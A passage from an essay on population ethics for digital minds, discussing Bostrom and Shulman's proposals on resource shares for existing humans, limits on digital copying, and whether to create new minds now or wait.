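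In the later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest more generous shares. Existing humanity might control, for example, 10% of accessible resources, and everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the total. In the logarithmic example, a 10% share reduces each human's welfare by 2.3 instead of 9.2. They also observe that total views are "not impatient" and value happiness equally wherever it occurs. The agent could therefore give existing people nearby resources that are available soon, and use distant galaxies for new minds much later. This seems to me the most promising part of their proposal, because each side gives up the resources that are least valuable by its own standards.

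The deal may be harder to keep than to make, because once the new minds exist, they will have claims of their own and will outnumber the humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. They compare protecting humans to existing support for the elderly, disabled people and white rhinos, but also ask whether it is fair to engineer someone's preferences to get their consent.

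### Limits on digital reproduction

A deal that reserves a share for existing minds will fail if anyone can create new claimants at will. Bostrom and Shulman propose adapting reproductive freedom to digital minds for three reasons. Someone who can mass-produce minds that support a cause can win any election in which each mind has a vote. A basic income for everybody soon becomes unaffordable if minds can multiply freely. And firms or states that create minds for profit may lack a parent's sympathy for them, so regulation has to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would go badly.

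The second reason is Malthus's argument on a much shorter timescale. If an economy doubles every year and its digital population doubles every month, after a year there are 4,096 times as many minds and only twice the resources, so each mind has 1/2,048 of its original share. In the 1,000-unit example, two doublings take the original 100 minds to 400, which is past the total view's best number, and four leave everyone below the neutral level. Whoever starts a copy may find it worthwhile as long as the copy earns enough to cover its running costs, because the loss falls mostly on everyone else. An agent with the total view would therefore support a limit too, though a looser one than an agent with the average view would.

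The Arb Research post disputes part of the argument about basic income. Non-discrimination doesn't require equal payments, and many countries already pay disability benefits to people with greater needs. Governments could also pay humans more than digital minds if humans need more to survive. This addresses the worry that equal payments would fall below what a human needs, but the total bill would still grow with every copy.

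The limits needn't be bans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who duplicated themselves might have to share one vote with the copies. That would remove the political reason for copying, but not the others. Requiring a bond large enough to support the new mind would address part of the economic problem. Neither measure guarantees that the new mind's life will go well, since a well-funded mind can still be miserable.

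One objection, from cultural evolution, is that limits would remove a valuable source of competition between cultures. On this argument, cultures stay healthy only when they compete, and the dominant human culture now faces so little competition that it is drifting towards decline. Large populations of digital minds, free to multiply and try different ways of living, would restore that competition. Strictly controlling what those minds value would also look a lot like slavery.

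The complaint about slavery is a reasonable objection to controlling minds' values, but a much weaker one to controlling their number. Competition also doesn't need unlimited copying, since communities could compete for a fixed number of permits. And it isn't clear that the winners of unregulated competition would be worth having, because a mind that copies itself quickly and enjoys nothing would do well. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override existing electorates' values in favour of whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run.

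### Whether to create now or wait

An agent can usually create more minds later if it has made too few, but it can't undo having made too many, because deleting the extra minds doesn't remove their lives from the calculation. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove the will to reverse them. Creating enough minds to form a majority of voters might be such a choice.

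Pausing minds is easier to reverse than deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping saved states of early AIs so that people can compensate them later. An agent could do the same with minds it lacks the resources to run. Storing them makes overcreation less serious but doesn't undo it, because the agent then owes running time to every stored mind.

Waiting can also use up resources, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to learn which view is right. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to the total and person-affecting views in the 1,000-unit example. Expanding to 368 minds now has an expected value of 233.9, slightly above the 230.3 from staying at 100. If the agent could wait and learn for certain which view is right before acting, the expected value would be 299.1, so it should wait even if the delay destroys up to about 27% of its resources. If there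 is only a 10% chance that waiting settles the question, it should accept a loss of no more than about 3.5%. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because philosophers have disagreed about population since Sidgwick.

An agent with access to other galaxies might lose only a tiny proportion of its resources by waiting, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach gradually. If this removes a billionth of the accessible resources each year, a delay of 1,000 years loses about a millionth. On the total view, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of permanently ruining the future by more than about one in a million. Existing minds needn't wait, because the agent can use nearby resources to extend and improve their lives before it decides whether to create new ones.
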